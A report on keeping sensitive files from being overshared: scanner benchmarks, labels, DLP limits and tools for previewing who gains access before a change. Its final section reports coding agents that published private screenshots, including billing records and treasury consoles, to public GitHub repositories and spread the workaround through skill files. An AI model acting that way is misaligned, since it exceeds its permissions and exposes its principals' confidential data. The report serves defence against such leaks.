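*ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) compared language models with conventional scanners on 422 short texts from computer screens, such as window titles and fragments of messages. The main score was the share of texts containing sensitive items in which a tool found every such item.

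| Tool | Texts with nothing missed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 37.7% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 35.4% |
| A simple set of patterns | 33.9% |

The two commercial scanners were at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for documents, not fragments of screen text. The gap might be much smaller on a payroll sheet. Google Cloud DLP is also a separate product from Drive's DLP rules.

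The image test used 221 artificial screenshots, 190 of which contained personal information. The three language models found every item in only 2 to 4 per cent of those 190, while a small detector that Beaumont had trained did so in 95 per cent. An item counted as found only if the tool drew a box closely around it, which it would need to do to black the item out. Beaumont notes that the language models often returned the right text but placed the boxes badly. Nadia only needs to know that the photograph shows a passport, so these scores don't mean that a language model would miss it.

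The false alarms are more relevant to her. They appear to come from the 31 screenshots with no personal information. Claude Opus 4.7 marked something in about a third of them, and Presidio did in almost half.

Beaumont works for Mediar and ranked the company's own detectors against competing tools, but denies using the test to sell a redaction product. The winning image detector was also trained on screenshots from the generator that made the test images, so it would probably do worse on real ones. The language models date from May 2026, and a company choosing a scanner should test current models on its own documents.

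### How files get their labels

Reading a sensitivity label is faster than scanning a file. Microsoft manages these labels through Purview, its set of data-protection tools. Google calls its version "classification labels."

| Source of the label | Microsoft Purview | Google Drive |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Users choose a label in Office apps | Users who can edit the file choose a label |
| The content | Automatic policies label Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files | DLP rules, custom models or Gemini label files |
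| A default | The library's or the user's default | The default for the owner's department or group |
| A program | Microsoft Graph | Google's Labels API |

A Confidential label is good evidence that somebody should review a file before sharing it, but a low label such as General is much weaker evidence that the file is harmless. Microsoft says a SharePoint library's default label is applied "without content inspection". If Nadia's library defaulted to General, a new payroll sheet could get that label just because she saved it there.

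In Drive, a new file's default classification label depends on its owner. Google's *Apply Default classification labels to new files automatically* describes setting the default by organisational unit or group, so the same payroll sheet could start with one label if someone in personnel created it and another if someone in marketing did.

Labels can also become outdated. By default, neither Purview's automatic policies nor Google's AI classification replaces a label that a person chose. If someone labels a budget General and later adds salaries to it, the label could stay General.

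Administrators can restrict who sees a Drive label, and Google says other users don't see it on the file. An agent working with Nadia's account might therefore treat a labelled file as unlabelled. Making a label field compulsory doesn't make labels reliable either, because users can still share a file without filling it in.

A Purview label can encrypt a file so that only certain people can open it, but a label without encryption needs a separate rule to block the share.

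### Labels on sites and folders

In Microsoft 365, a site can have its own sensitivity label, which controls settings such as guest access and whether the site is Private or Public. Files in the site don't inherit this label, as Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to protect collaborative workspaces (groups and sites)* explains, so an unlabelled payroll sheet in a Confidential site stays unlabelled.

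SharePoint allows someone to upload a Confidential file to a site labelled General. It records the mismatch in the audit log and emails the uploader and the site's owners and administrators. They can then move the file, but people with access to the site can open it in the meantime. Administrators can turn these emails off.

Applying a label to a site can expose files. A label that controls privacy is set to Public by default, and applying it replaces the site's existing privacy setting. An agent told to label every unlabelled site could therefore make a private team site Public, and by default all employees can edit a Public team site. Tightening the label later may not undo the exposure. If an administrator changes it to forbid guests, guests who already have access to the site keep that access.

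Google Drive has no equivalent of a site label. According to Google's documentation, folders and shared drives can't have classification labels, so a reviewer has to check the label on each file.

SharePoint's default library labels apply only to new and edited files. Microsoft planned to extend them to existing files in July 2026, according to *Apply default SharePoint library labels to data at rest*. Administrators should check whether this has happened before relying on it.

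### Rules that act before and after sharing

A DLP rule can stop a share only if the scanner has already found the sensitive content. In Drive, editing a file triggers a scan, but sharing it doesn't. If the scan has found the payroll data, a rule can block external sharing, or warn Nadia and let her share the file anyway. These actions apply only to sharing outside the organisation, so they wouldn't stop her from sharing the payroll sheet with 3,000 colleagues.

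Microsoft's scanner can also find sensitive content after sharing. According to an older copy of Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, SharePoint and OneDrive block external users as soon as the scanner detects sensitive information, whether or not anyone has shared the file. Internal users keep their access, although a stricter setting blocks everyone except the owner, the last person to modify the file and the site's administrator. Microsoft counts anyone with a non-guest account as internal, which would include members copied in from another company's directory.

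To close the gap before the first scan, an administrator can block guests from new files until it finishes:

```
Set-SPOTenant -MarkNewFilesSensitiveByDefault BlockExternalSharing
```

Microsoft's *Prevent guest access to files while DLP rules are applied* warns that the setting, which blocks guests from a file until it has been scanned, doesn't cover changes to existing files. If someone shares a harmless spreadsheet with guests and later pastes salaries into it, the guests can read them until the next scan. The setting also blocks guests from files in any location that no DLP policy covers. In an older announcement, Microsoft expected scanning to take less than five minutes in 95 per cent of cases.

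Older files can take much longer:

- A new Drive rule can take up to 24 hours to take effect, and Google warns that scanning existing files can take a few hours, a day or longer.
- Google's AI classification scans stored files at least once within one to two weeks. With Gemini, an administrator has to turn on scanning of inactive files separately.
- Purview requires a simulation before it labels anything automatically, which can take 12 hours.
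- Purview could label at most 100,000 files a day across an organisation. Microsoft's *Auto-labeling scale increase for SharePoint and OneDrive* announced an increase to as many as 500,000, due by late October 2026. Labelling a million files would then take at least two days instead of ten.

A new Purview detector applies only to files created or changed after an administrator sets it up. Microsoft recommends running a separate on-demand classification to cover files left untouched for years.

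Other tools deal with exposure after it happens. Microsoft's *File Quarantine action for SharePoint and OneDrive* (2026) describes moving a file to a site controlled by administrators when the file breaks a rule. Ke and Minasyan's *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) presents an assessment that lists files that may be shared too widely, so that security staff can remove their sharing links.

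### Files that a scanner can't read

A scan that finds no matches may still have missed sensitive content, because some files are unreadable and the scanner may read only part of others. Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits* lists some of these limits for Drive.

| Content | Google Drive | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Long documents | DLP checks only the first 10 MB of extracted text | DLP extracts at most 2 MB of text |
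| Large files | DLP can't extract text from files over 50 MB, except Google's own formats | Purview's limits vary by service |
| Images | Drive can use OCR | An administrator has to turn OCR on |
| Archives | DLP scans up to 1,000 files in a zip file | Automatic labelling doesn't support zip files |
| Audio and video | DLP doesn't scan them | Automatic labelling doesn't support them |
| Password-protected files | DLP can't read their contents | The scanner may be unable to read them |

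Turning on OCR may not help with old images. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that OCR in its Syntex service worked only on images uploaded after an administrator had enabled it. If the same limit applies in Nadia's organisation, OCR would not read a passport photograph from the previous year.

Drive's DLP doesn't scan comments in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, so it would miss a salary mentioned in a comment. When a rule changes, DLP checks only the latest version of each existing file, so it could miss addresses that were deleted but remain in an earlier version. As a partial safeguard, if an organisation has a rule that blocks external sharing, Google stops outsiders from viewing the version history of any file that has ever had a rule applied to it.

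Scanners don't always report their failures. Microsoft's DLP has a condition for files that it couldn't scan, but the same older policy reference lists this condition for email and employees' devices, not for SharePoint or OneDrive. Even for email, some failures went unnoticed. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that administrators would be able to detect scans that had timed out or failed because of processing limits. The feature is off by default.

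Microsoft's *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention fails to scan* gives an example of a safer approach for devices, a policy that stops employees from copying unreadable files to a USB drive. It explains, "There might be sensitive information in those files, but we don't know."

Before a folder or drive is shared, the search results should likewise list any unreadable file as unknown, never as safe. This may be impractical for a film company whose folders contain mostly video, but the owner could check those files and approve them by name.

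### A procedure for one folder

Because a scan can take hours or days, a company should scan and label its files in advance. A person or agent about to share a folder can then follow these steps:

1. List every file that the share would expose, including files in subfolders.
2. Read the labels using an account that can see all of them. Send any file labelled Confidential or higher for review.
3. Scan the unlabelled files. Also scan files with a low label if it came from a default or if someone has edited the file since choosing it. SharePoint's audit log can show whether a label came from the library's default.
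4. Mark a file as unknown if the scanner couldn't read it, read only part of it or hasn't finished.
5. Report the results by file name, with the date of the scan and the version scanned. Scan a file again if it changes before the share.

Suppose this produces the following results for Nadia's folder:

| Result | Files | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential label | 1 | Leave it out unless its owner approves the share |
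| Flagged by the scanner | 16 | Open and check each file |
| Unknown | 12 | Ask the owner, or leave the file out |
| Nothing found | 271 | Share if the recipient should have these files |

Nadia has to deal with 29 files instead of 300. She can put the approved files in a new folder and share that, so the agency won't have access to anything her colleagues later save in "Rebrand". If the scanner relies on patterns, it may have missed the memo about job cuts, so she should at least read the names of the other 271 files.

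Labelling the older files may cost money. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Licensing Auto-Label Policies for Sensitivity Labels* (2025), Microsoft charged $185 to label 100,000 files through its programming interface, which supported only Office documents and PDFs, while Purview's automatic policies required a licence for everyone with access to a site the policies covered.

### Giving the scanner access

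One objection to scanning is that it gives another system access to the content. If Nadia's company lets an outside service read an entire drive to look for payroll data, that service can read every payroll sheet, and so can anyone who steals its credentials.

The objection is weaker for scanners built into Drive or SharePoint, because Google or Microsoft already stores the files and extracts their text for search. Google also says that content classified by Gemini stays within the customer's Workspace environment and isn't used to train Google's models. Employees' access to the results remains a concern. Microsoft requires one role to see a file's label and another to view its contents. An agent deciding whether to share a folder may need only the labels.

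An agent that reads the files itself might also repeat what it finds. In another part of the benchmark, Beaumont gave language models 25 computer tasks in which the screen contained planted personal or confidential details, then asked for a brief summary or next step. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated at least one detail in 80 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in 64 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 36 per cent. The sample was small, and some of the names may have been useful in a summary. Still, a company can avoid the problem by using a separate scanner that reports to the agent only that a file contains payroll data, not the salaries.

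Some companies encrypt Drive files with keys that Google doesn't hold. Google's AI classification can't read those files, so their sensitivity is unknown, and someone with the key has to check them before the folder or drive is shared.

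## Listing who gains access to what before a change is made

A scan for sensitive files requires a list of what a share would expose, and anyone deciding whether to go ahead also needs to know who would gain access. A program can work out both before the change is made. AWS and Google Cloud offer tools that do part of this, but Google Drive and SharePoint leave most of it to the customer.

### The algorithm

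For a shared folder, the program reads the current grants, replaces each group with its members, and goes through the subfolders, applying exceptions and overrides. It then repeats the calculation with the new grant and subtracts the first result from the second.

```
function access(state, top):
    allowed = {}
    unknown = {}
    waiting = [(top, grants that top inherits)]
    while waiting is not empty:
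        (item, inherited) = remove one entry from waiting
        if item blocks inheritance:
            inherited = only the grants that it cannot block
        grants = inherited + grants stored on item
        for each grant in grants:
            for each person in expand(grant.principal):
                for each action in grant.role:
                    if no denial or override blocks it:
                        add (person, action, item) to allowed
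        if the account cannot list the children of item:
            add item to unknown
        else:
            for each child of item:
                add (child, grants) to waiting
    return allowed, unknown

before = access(current state, top)
after  = access(current state with the change, top)
reach  = after.allowed − before.allowed
```

The `expand` step has to follow groups inside other groups. It should also record which groups it has visited, because two groups that contain each other would otherwise keep it running forever.

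The hardest part is working out the current state with the change applied, because the program has to reproduce what the platform's command does. If the program only adds one line to the folder's permission list, it gets the right answer for the Launch folder in Drive but misses the salary files that SharePoint's Share button would expose.

The starting point, `top`, depends on the change. For a shared folder it is the folder, and for an account-wide storage setting it is the whole account. Adding Tom to the Finance group has no single starting point, so the program first has to find every place where the group has a grant.

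### How many calls a large drive needs

Suppose a drive holds 100,000 files in 5,000 folders, and its grants name 200 groups. The number of calls depends mainly on how much information each reply contains. These estimates assume that each folder's contents fit in one reply, expanding a group takes one call, and the program can make ten calls a second.

| Method | Calls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| List each folder, then request each item's permissions separately | 5,000 + 105,000 + 200 = 110,200 | About 3 hours |
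| List each folder, with permissions in the reply | 5,000 + 200 = 5,200 | About 9 minutes |
| Fetch the whole drive in pages of 1,000 items, with permissions and parent folders in the reply | 105 + 200 = 305 | About 30 seconds |

A service may not support the faster methods, so a developer should check its current page sizes and rate limits. An agent has to use the slowest method if its only permissions tool, like Google's, handles one file at a time.

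The second calculation needs no more calls, because the program can add the proposed grant to its own copy of the permissions.

Before sharing a Drive folder, a program can list the files that the share would cover and assume that none of the recipients can read them yet. This avoids reading the permissions on every file. The resulting count may be too high, but it won't be too low as long as the list is complete.

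### Listing new access and proving its absence

Enumeration means listing every newly allowed combination of user, action and object. It works for 300 files and 50 people, but not for a bucket policy that lets any AWS account read any file whose name starts with "reports/". The bucket's owner has no list of all AWS accounts, and the policy also covers files that don't exist yet.

A company can choose a kind of access to forbid, such as an outsider reading a payroll file, and use a program to prove that the new rules would never allow it. The program doesn't have to list every outsider or file.

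But a proof that a change breaks no access rules covers only the rules someone thought to write. When the agent gave Lena a role on a folder of 90 buckets instead of on one bucket, it broke no rule against outside access, because Lena is an employee. A list of the access she would gain would have shown the other 89 buckets.

### Change-impact analysis

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that compares two versions of a policy and finds every kind of request whose result differs. The administrator doesn't have to say in advance what would count as a mistake.

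In one example, faculty at a university can view and assign two kinds of grades, internal and external. Someone adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave reports eight changes that grant new access, four of them involving external grades, which assistants were not supposed to access. There are eight because Margrave lists each combination of action and grade type twice, once for assistants who are also students and once for those who aren't.

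A later edit lets relatives of faculty members take courses and receive grades. Some of the changes Margrave lists involve the faculty role. This is a clue that a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive grades, although the administrator still has to notice it.

Margrave treats each role, action and type of resource as a yes-or-no variable. It turns a policy into a diagram in which each path through the variables leads to a decision, such as permit or deny, and merges identical branches to keep the diagram small. To compare two policies, it combines their diagrams so that each path leads to both policies' decisions.

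The merging makes the diagram much smaller. The researchers tested Margrave on the policy of a program for managing academic conferences, which needed 50 variables with about 10¹⁵ possible combinations. The diagram of the changes had only 1,133 nodes, and Margrave computed it in two milliseconds.

The 2005 version didn't support resources arranged in a hierarchy, so it couldn't follow a grant from a folder to the files inside. A later thesis, *Margrave*, describes an improved version that can also analyse several policies together.

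### Policies as logic: a worked example

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates access policies into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that one policy allows and another doesn't.

Their example has two policies for a university course:

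- Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers.
- Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers.

With *p* for the person's group and *r* for the file, and with reading as the only action, the policies become:

X = (*p* = students ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistants ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))

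Y = (*r* is in the course folder) ∧ ¬(*p* = students ∧ *r* = answers)

If somebody replaces policy X with policy Y, the new access is every request that Y allows and X does not. If a solver can show that no such request exists, the edit grants nothing new.

| Request | Allowed by X | Allowed by Y |
|---|---|---|
| A student reads the exam | Yes | Yes |
| A student reads the answers | No | No |
| An assistant reads the exam | Yes | Yes |
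| An assistant reads the answers | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant reads the class roster | No | Yes |
| A stranger reads the answers | No | Yes |

An administrator who tested only the two groups and two files named in policy X would see no difference between X and Y, because both policies give the same results in the first four rows. But policy Y makes the folder public. In the last row, *p* is "stranger" and *r* is "answers". Y allows this request because the file is in the course folder and the stranger isn't a student, but neither half of X allows it.

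A single example like this proves that the edit grants new access, but doesn't show how much. AWS's tools therefore run Zelkova repeatedly with increasingly specific queries and use the results to describe whole classes of access.

Wildcards in policies make the general problem very hard for a computer, but most real policies are simple enough to analyse quickly. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova resolves 99 per cent of queries in less than 160 milliseconds.

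### What the AWS and Google Cloud tools cover

| Tool | Question it can answer | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access preview | Which outsiders would gain or lose access to this resource? | Users inside the account |
| AWS CheckNoNewAccess | Does this policy allow anything that the old one didn't? | All other policies and settings |
| AWS CheckNoPublicAccess | Could this policy make the resource public? | Named outsiders and public ACLs |
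| Google Cloud Policy Analyzer | Who has access now? | Proposed changes |
| Google Cloud Policy Simulator | Which recent requests would have a different result? | Access that nobody has tried to use |

### AWS access previews

Of these tools, an access preview comes closest to listing who gains access. According to AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs*, the caller submits a resource's proposed settings, such as a bucket's policy and ACLs, and AWS returns a list of findings, each marked as new, changed or unchanged. AWS's *AccessPreviewFinding* shows that each finding can include the outside principal, the permitted actions and whether the access is public.

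The S3 website has a button for the same preview. In an example from AWS's *Validate access to your S3 buckets before deploying permissions changes*, an administrator replaces public access to a bucket with access for one outside account. The preview shows that public access would end and that the account would gain read and write access. The preview is optional, so an agent that changes the policy through the programming interface has to request one separately.

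The preview covers only public access and access from other AWS accounts, because AWS trusts principals within the analyzer's "zone of trust", which here is the account. If a new policy opened a payroll bucket to every user in the company's account, the preview would show nothing. AWS has a separate internal access analyzer for selected resources, but describes it as a way to review existing access.

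A caller can propose Block Public Access settings for a bucket, but the guide doesn't mention proposing them for the whole account. It therefore gives no direct way to test the account-wide switch that exposed 4,612 files in the six-bucket example.

Some results also need careful reading:

- If the caller previews a new bucket without specifying its Block Public Access settings, AWS assumes that they are off. New buckets now have them on by default, so the preview can show public access that the real bucket wouldn't have.
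- A company can set rules that automatically archive findings it considers intended. An agent that counts only active findings would miss any new access that these rules cover.
- The guide names five types of resource. AWS (2022) announced six more, and the current technical reference lists 17, so a developer should check the reference before assuming that a resource isn't supported.

### AWS checks on a single policy

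CheckNoNewAccess compares an edited policy with a reference, usually the existing version, and returns a pass or a fail. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check fails if Zelkova can't settle a question. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the edited policy allows nothing the reference doesn't. A failed check identifies only one responsible statement at a time, so an administrator may have to fix it and run the check again to find the next.

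CheckNoNewAccess can miss a change that gives somebody new access, because it examines only the policies the caller submits. In the earlier S3 example, deleting the statement that admitted everyone let a locked-out partner back into the bucket. The deletion narrows the policy, so the check should pass. An access preview should be more reliable here because it takes Block Public Access into account.

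CheckNoPublicAccess needs only one policy and a resource type, and AWS's page *CheckNoPublicAccess* lists 26 types. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes AWS's definition of public, which doesn't cover access for a few named accounts, so a policy that gives one supplier access would pass. The policy of a bucket whose files have public ACLs could also pass, because the check doesn't read ACLs.

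The third check, CheckAccessNotGranted, gives the most direct proof. The caller lists forbidden actions or resources, and AWS tests whether the policy allows them. AWS charges for each of these checks, according to its *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

### When several policies decide together

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking policies one at a time isn't enough. In its example, a role called Ace in one AWS account needs to read a bucket called Photo in another. The bucket's policy can allow access to Ace's whole account, but Ace also needs permission from a policy in its own account.

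Suppose the bucket's owner gave an account access last year. If an administrator of that account gives Ace permission today, Ace can read the photos in the bucket, even though the bucket's policy hasn't changed and doesn't mention Ace. Analysing that policy alone would give the same result before and after Ace got permission.

The researchers built a model that evaluates all the relevant policies together, and several AWS applications now use it. When they tested it against the real system, they found unusual cases that led AWS to improve its documentation. A customer who writes an access calculator from a vendor's documentation should also test it against the real system.

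### Google Cloud's Policy Simulator replays past requests

Google Cloud's Policy Simulator tests a proposed policy only against requests that people and programs have already made, so it does not list everything a new grant would allow. According to *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, it evaluates access attempts logged in the last 90 days under the current and proposed policies and reports any that would have a different result.

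Suppose Lena had tried to open sales-reports and been denied access. The simulator could report that she would gain access to that bucket, but it wouldn't list the other 89 buckets that the folder grant opens, because she had never tried to use them. A reviewer who took the report as a full list would conclude that the grant gives Lena only the access she needs.

The simulator is much better suited to testing the removal of access, which is the use Google Cloud emphasises. Before deleting Lena's folder grant, an administrator could check whether she had used it for anything besides sales-reports.

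A Google Cloud simulation of a permission change fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 access logs for the 90-day period, or about 56 a day. Simulating a change on a folder uses the whole organisation's logs, so a busy company may be unable to test folder grants at all. Google Cloud also describes a command-line version that replays only the most recent 1,000 logs.

### Policy Analyzer covers existing access

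Policy Analyzer can list, for example, who can read a certain bucket or which virtual machines Tal can delete. It has no field for a proposed policy, so it can list only the access that exists before a change.

It also ignores some of the rules that affect access, according to Google Cloud. It doesn't account for deny policies or public access prevention, so it can list people who don't have access. It doesn't account for bucket ACLs either, so it can leave out people who have access.

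If a list of who has access before a change includes too many people, it can hide who would gain access. Suppose a deny policy stops the engineering group from creating keys in a production project, but Policy Analyzer still lists the engineers as having that access. If somebody then plans to delete the deny policy, a comparison based on this list would show no new access, because the engineers were already on it.

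Long lists can be incomplete too. Policy Analyzer expands a group to at most 1,000 members and a container to at most 1,000 resources, or 100,000 in a slower type of query. If the caller requests it, the tool can also check who could act as a service account, which would catch some indirect access that a simple list misses.

An agent can use Policy Analyzer through MCP, but Google limits that version to one project at a time. The tool examines only policies inside the project, so an agent that asked who could read the payroll project's files wouldn't see the role that Lena holds on the folder containing the project. The reply's `fullyExplored` field shows whether the analysis finished, but the folder's grants are missing even when the field is true.

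### Azure, Google Drive and SharePoint

Azure's command for listing role assignments also shows existing grants. Before adding a role, an administrator can run it with the option to include parent scopes, list the resources under the proposed scope, and work out what access the new role would add.

Drive and SharePoint don't appear to preview a proposed share. Their sharing calls create the permission immediately. SharePoint's Check Permissions tool shows what a person can already open, which helps establish their access before the change.

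An owner can first test the share on a spare folder, using harmless files and a second account. The test shows how the platform treats restricted subfolders, but not which files the real share would expose. To list those files, the owner needs a program like the one above.

### Systems based on Google's Zanzibar

Some systems store permissions in a form that makes these questions easier to answer. In Zanzibar, Google's system for access lists, each record is a relation between an object and a user or a set of users. Anna's office move could look like this, in a simplified version of the notation that Pang and colleagues use:

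```
folder:office-move#viewer@group:removals#member
group:removals#member@user:tom
doc:timetable#parent@folder:office-move
```

The records list the members of the removals group as viewers of the folder, Tom as a member of the group, and the timetable as a document in the folder. A separate rule, written once for all documents, gives anyone who can view a folder access to the documents inside it.

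Zanzibar's Read request returns only stored records. A program that uses it to look up the timetable's viewers finds none, because all three records grant access indirectly. The Expand request also applies the rules and returns a tree that leads from the timetable to its folder and then to the removals group, which the program can expand again to find Tom.

Expand shows who can view one document. To preview the effect of adding Tom to a group, a program needs the opposite query, which lists every document that Tom can view. The 2019 paper describes no such query, though Zanzibar lets programs follow changes to the records and build their own index. Later systems added one, which OpenFGA calls ListObjects. OpenFGA is open source and implements Zanzibar's design, according to its *What is Google Zanzibar?*.

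With that query, a developer can list Tom's documents, add the proposed membership to a test copy of the records, and list his documents again. This is quick for one person. For a group of 2,000 people, it may be faster to start from the documents and find everyone who can view each one.

A program that checks a large drive folder by folder will miss a file if somebody moves it from a folder the program hasn't reached into one it has already checked. Zanzibar also avoids this problem, because it evaluates each request against the records as they stood at a single moment. Drive uses Zanzibar internally, but a customer's program still has to work through Drive's own interface.

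### When hidden content looks empty

A program can list only what its account can see. If it requests the contents of a limited-access folder that the account can't open, Google returns an empty list.

Suppose an agent's account can read a folder called Projects but not its limited-access subfolder, Board. The agent surveys the drive and reports that Board is empty. The owner decides that an empty folder doesn't need limited access and turns it off. If Board holds 200 files and Projects has 30 readers who couldn't open them before, the change creates 6,000 new pairs of a person and a file they can open.

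The agent could have avoided the mistake by also reading `capabilities.canListChildren`, which Drive sets to false if the account can't list a folder's contents. A program should check this field for every folder and record the contents as unknown when the value is false. The field doesn't show how many files are inside, so somebody with access still has to look.

The error is harmless if somebody only shares Projects, but it matters when they use the survey to decide whether to remove the limited-access setting.

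An item missing from a listing is harder to detect because the program has no entry to mark as unknown. The surest solution is to run the survey with an account that can see everything, but an agent with that account could also read and reveal more. A company could instead have a separate service run the survey and return only the numbers of files and people affected.

Google Cloud's Policy Simulator handles missing information better. If the caller isn't allowed to see a group's members or a relevant policy, the simulator marks the result as unknown and gives the reason.

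### Counting access that may or may not exist

A program can list who gains access by subtracting current access from access after the change, but the list will be incomplete if it can't see everyone affected. Suppose Anna shares a folder of 40 files with a Google Group run by Tom's firm, and she can't see the group's members. The program can't list each new grant of access, but it should still report that an unknown number of people would gain access to 40 files. If it counted the group as one user, it would report 40 new grants of access, and if it left the group out, it would report none.

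Conditional grants cause a different problem. A cautious program includes access after the change if it might exist, but includes access before the change only if it definitely exists:

largest possible reach = (certain or possible access after) \ (certain access before)

Suppose a contractor can read a bucket only from the office network, and an administrator plans to remove that condition. If the program counts the contractor as already having access, it will find no change. Under the cautious rule, it reports that the contractor may gain access, which is correct whenever the contractor works from home.

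The rule can produce false alarms if a conditional grant is the same before and after the change. The program can remove them by ignoring grants that the change doesn't affect.

Policy Analyzer can evaluate time-based conditions if the caller supplies a time, so it can show who can access a bucket at 7 p.m., for example. A check for noon would miss a grant that applies only in the evening. If Policy Analyzer can't evaluate a condition, it includes the grant and marks it as conditional.

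The program can't list every member of a group such as allUsers, which includes everyone on the internet, so it should report the group as a whole, for instance "anyone on the internet can read 4,000 files". Listing the company's 3,000 employees instead would make the exposure look much smaller than it is.

The subtraction also has to treat these classes as sets of individual people. If a file is already public, giving Tom permission to read it adds nothing, even if he wasn't listed before. If Tom is the only reader and somebody makes the file public, everyone except Tom gains access. A program that compares only the names on the two lists would report a change in the first case and might count the public as one new reader in the second.

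## What AI agents have done when sharing and publishing

An agent can expose private content without changing any existing permission, by copying the content to a public place. Listing who would gain access before a permission change doesn't catch this. In 2026, coding agents at hundreds of organisations posted screenshots of unreleased software publicly. They were trying to show colleagues that a code change worked, and they had no official way to attach images to a private pull request from the command line.

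### Screenshots in new public repositories

Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, gave the exact number of organisations as 343. Glow did not name them, but they included a frontier AI lab, a Fortune 500 travel company and one of the world's largest technology companies.

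Each case Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to prove that a visual change to some software had worked. Reviewers wanted to see the screen before and after the change. A person can drag an image into a pull request on GitHub's website, but coding agents usually work through text commands. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, could not upload images at the time, so the agents put them in a public repository, where reviewers could see them.

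At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. To show the result, the agent created a public repository under the developer's own GitHub username and uploaded screenshots there. The screenshots showed a utility company's billing records, and anyone could still open them when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

The agent let anyone read screenshots of the billing system and the company's private code, adding one new triple, (anyone, read, screenshot), for each image. It didn't need to change who could open the originals, so a reviewer who compared access to either of them before and after would have found no difference.

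In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. Developers often use one GitHub account for both personal and company projects. An agent signed in to such an account can read the company's private code and also create public repositories outside the company's control. A company can allow only the owners of its GitHub organisation to change a repository's visibility, but that restriction doesn't apply to repositories in an employee's personal account.

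A company that searched only its own GitHub organisation would therefore have missed most of these images. Glow recommends starting the search with everyone who has committed to the company's private repositories, including people who have since left. It also recommends checking gists and releases. A release is a published version of a project, and images attached to it don't appear in the repository's file list. Scanners that read only text will miss a password shown in a screenshot.

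### The agent's stated reasoning

Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab using Claude Code with Opus 5, a model from Anthropic. The agent's task was to change a header's colour in a private version of the game Minesweeper and show the result. The agent created a public repository called `sweeper-demo/pr-assets` and put two screenshots in it.

In its reasoning, the agent noted that the game's repository was private and that "GitHub cannot render images from a private repo in a PR description". It explained that GitHub fetches such images without signing in, so reviewers would see broken pictures. It concluded that it could meet both of its requirements, "reviewers see the images" and "nothing but index.html in the repo", only by hosting the images elsewhere.

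The agent therefore knew that the game was private and the new repository was public. But it treated privacy only as a technical obstacle to displaying the pictures, and neither of its two requirements was to keep the pictures confidential.

The agent could instead have left the screenshots on the developer's computer and asked the developer to drag them into the pull request. It could also have put them in a second private repository, given the reviewers access and sent them an ordinary link, which they would have had to click to see the images. A public repository was necessary only if the images had to appear inside the pull request without any help from a person.

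The agent also linked to the images by commit hash, so deleting them from the current files would not break the old links.

Glow says this reasoning is representative of agents at many of the affected organisations. The lab test is good evidence of what one agent wrote during one task. Glow's broader claim is harder to check, because a public repository normally contains the images an agent published but not its reasons for publishing them. An agent's written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced its choice.

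### How the workaround spread

At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small open-source program for posting screenshots where code reviewers can see them. At several large companies, an agent found gitshot on its own and used it to get around the limitation in `gh`. Gitshot puts images under a tag called `_gitshot`, so anyone who knows the tag can look for them.

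Glow found more than 100 public accounts leaking internal work this way. One financial services firm exposed its treasury and settlement console, a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client, and two recordings showing how staff move money through the console. At a payments company, four employees each had a gitshot repository.

At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots as a workaround in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the workaround as a skill for use on every development ticket. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The agents uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release.

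A skill file makes such a mistake more persistent. The first agent found a workaround only after running into the upload problem, but agents that follow the file can publish images without trying a private route first. Correcting one agent in one conversation won't change what the others do.

### Private routes and GitHub's later fix

Workarounds that kept images private already existed while agents were publishing these images. *gh-image* (2026), a free add-on for `gh`, used the same internal upload address as GitHub's website. According to its instructions, an uploaded image has the same visibility as its repository, so images in private repositories stay private.

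Sheldon (2026), in *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments*, showed that a short command could use that address with an ordinary GitHub login token. Sheldon had learned the method from a skill file published by the software company Intercom, and had Claude use it to add a picture to a GitHub issue. So skill files were spreading a safer method as well as the public one. But GitHub had not documented the address, and Sheldon wasn't sure GitHub meant to allow this use.

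An official method arrived on 1 September, when GitHub (2026) added an `--attach` option to `gh`:

```
gh pr comment 42 --body "New header" --attach ./header.png
```

The option uploads an image or video and places it in the pull request, issue or comment. GitHub named coding agents as users of the feature.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Version 1.0.4 of gh-image is available |
| Early July | Agents at the software vendor start publishing screenshots |
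| 3 August | Sheldon describes the undocumented upload method |
| 1 September | GitHub adds `--attach` in version 2.99.0 of `gh` |
| 9 September | Glow starts notifying affected organisations |
| 29 September | Glow publishes its study |

So the limitation no longer applied by the time most people read about it. The day after Glow's study appeared, Markovic (2026) still wrote in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that GitHub's image upload worked only in the browser.

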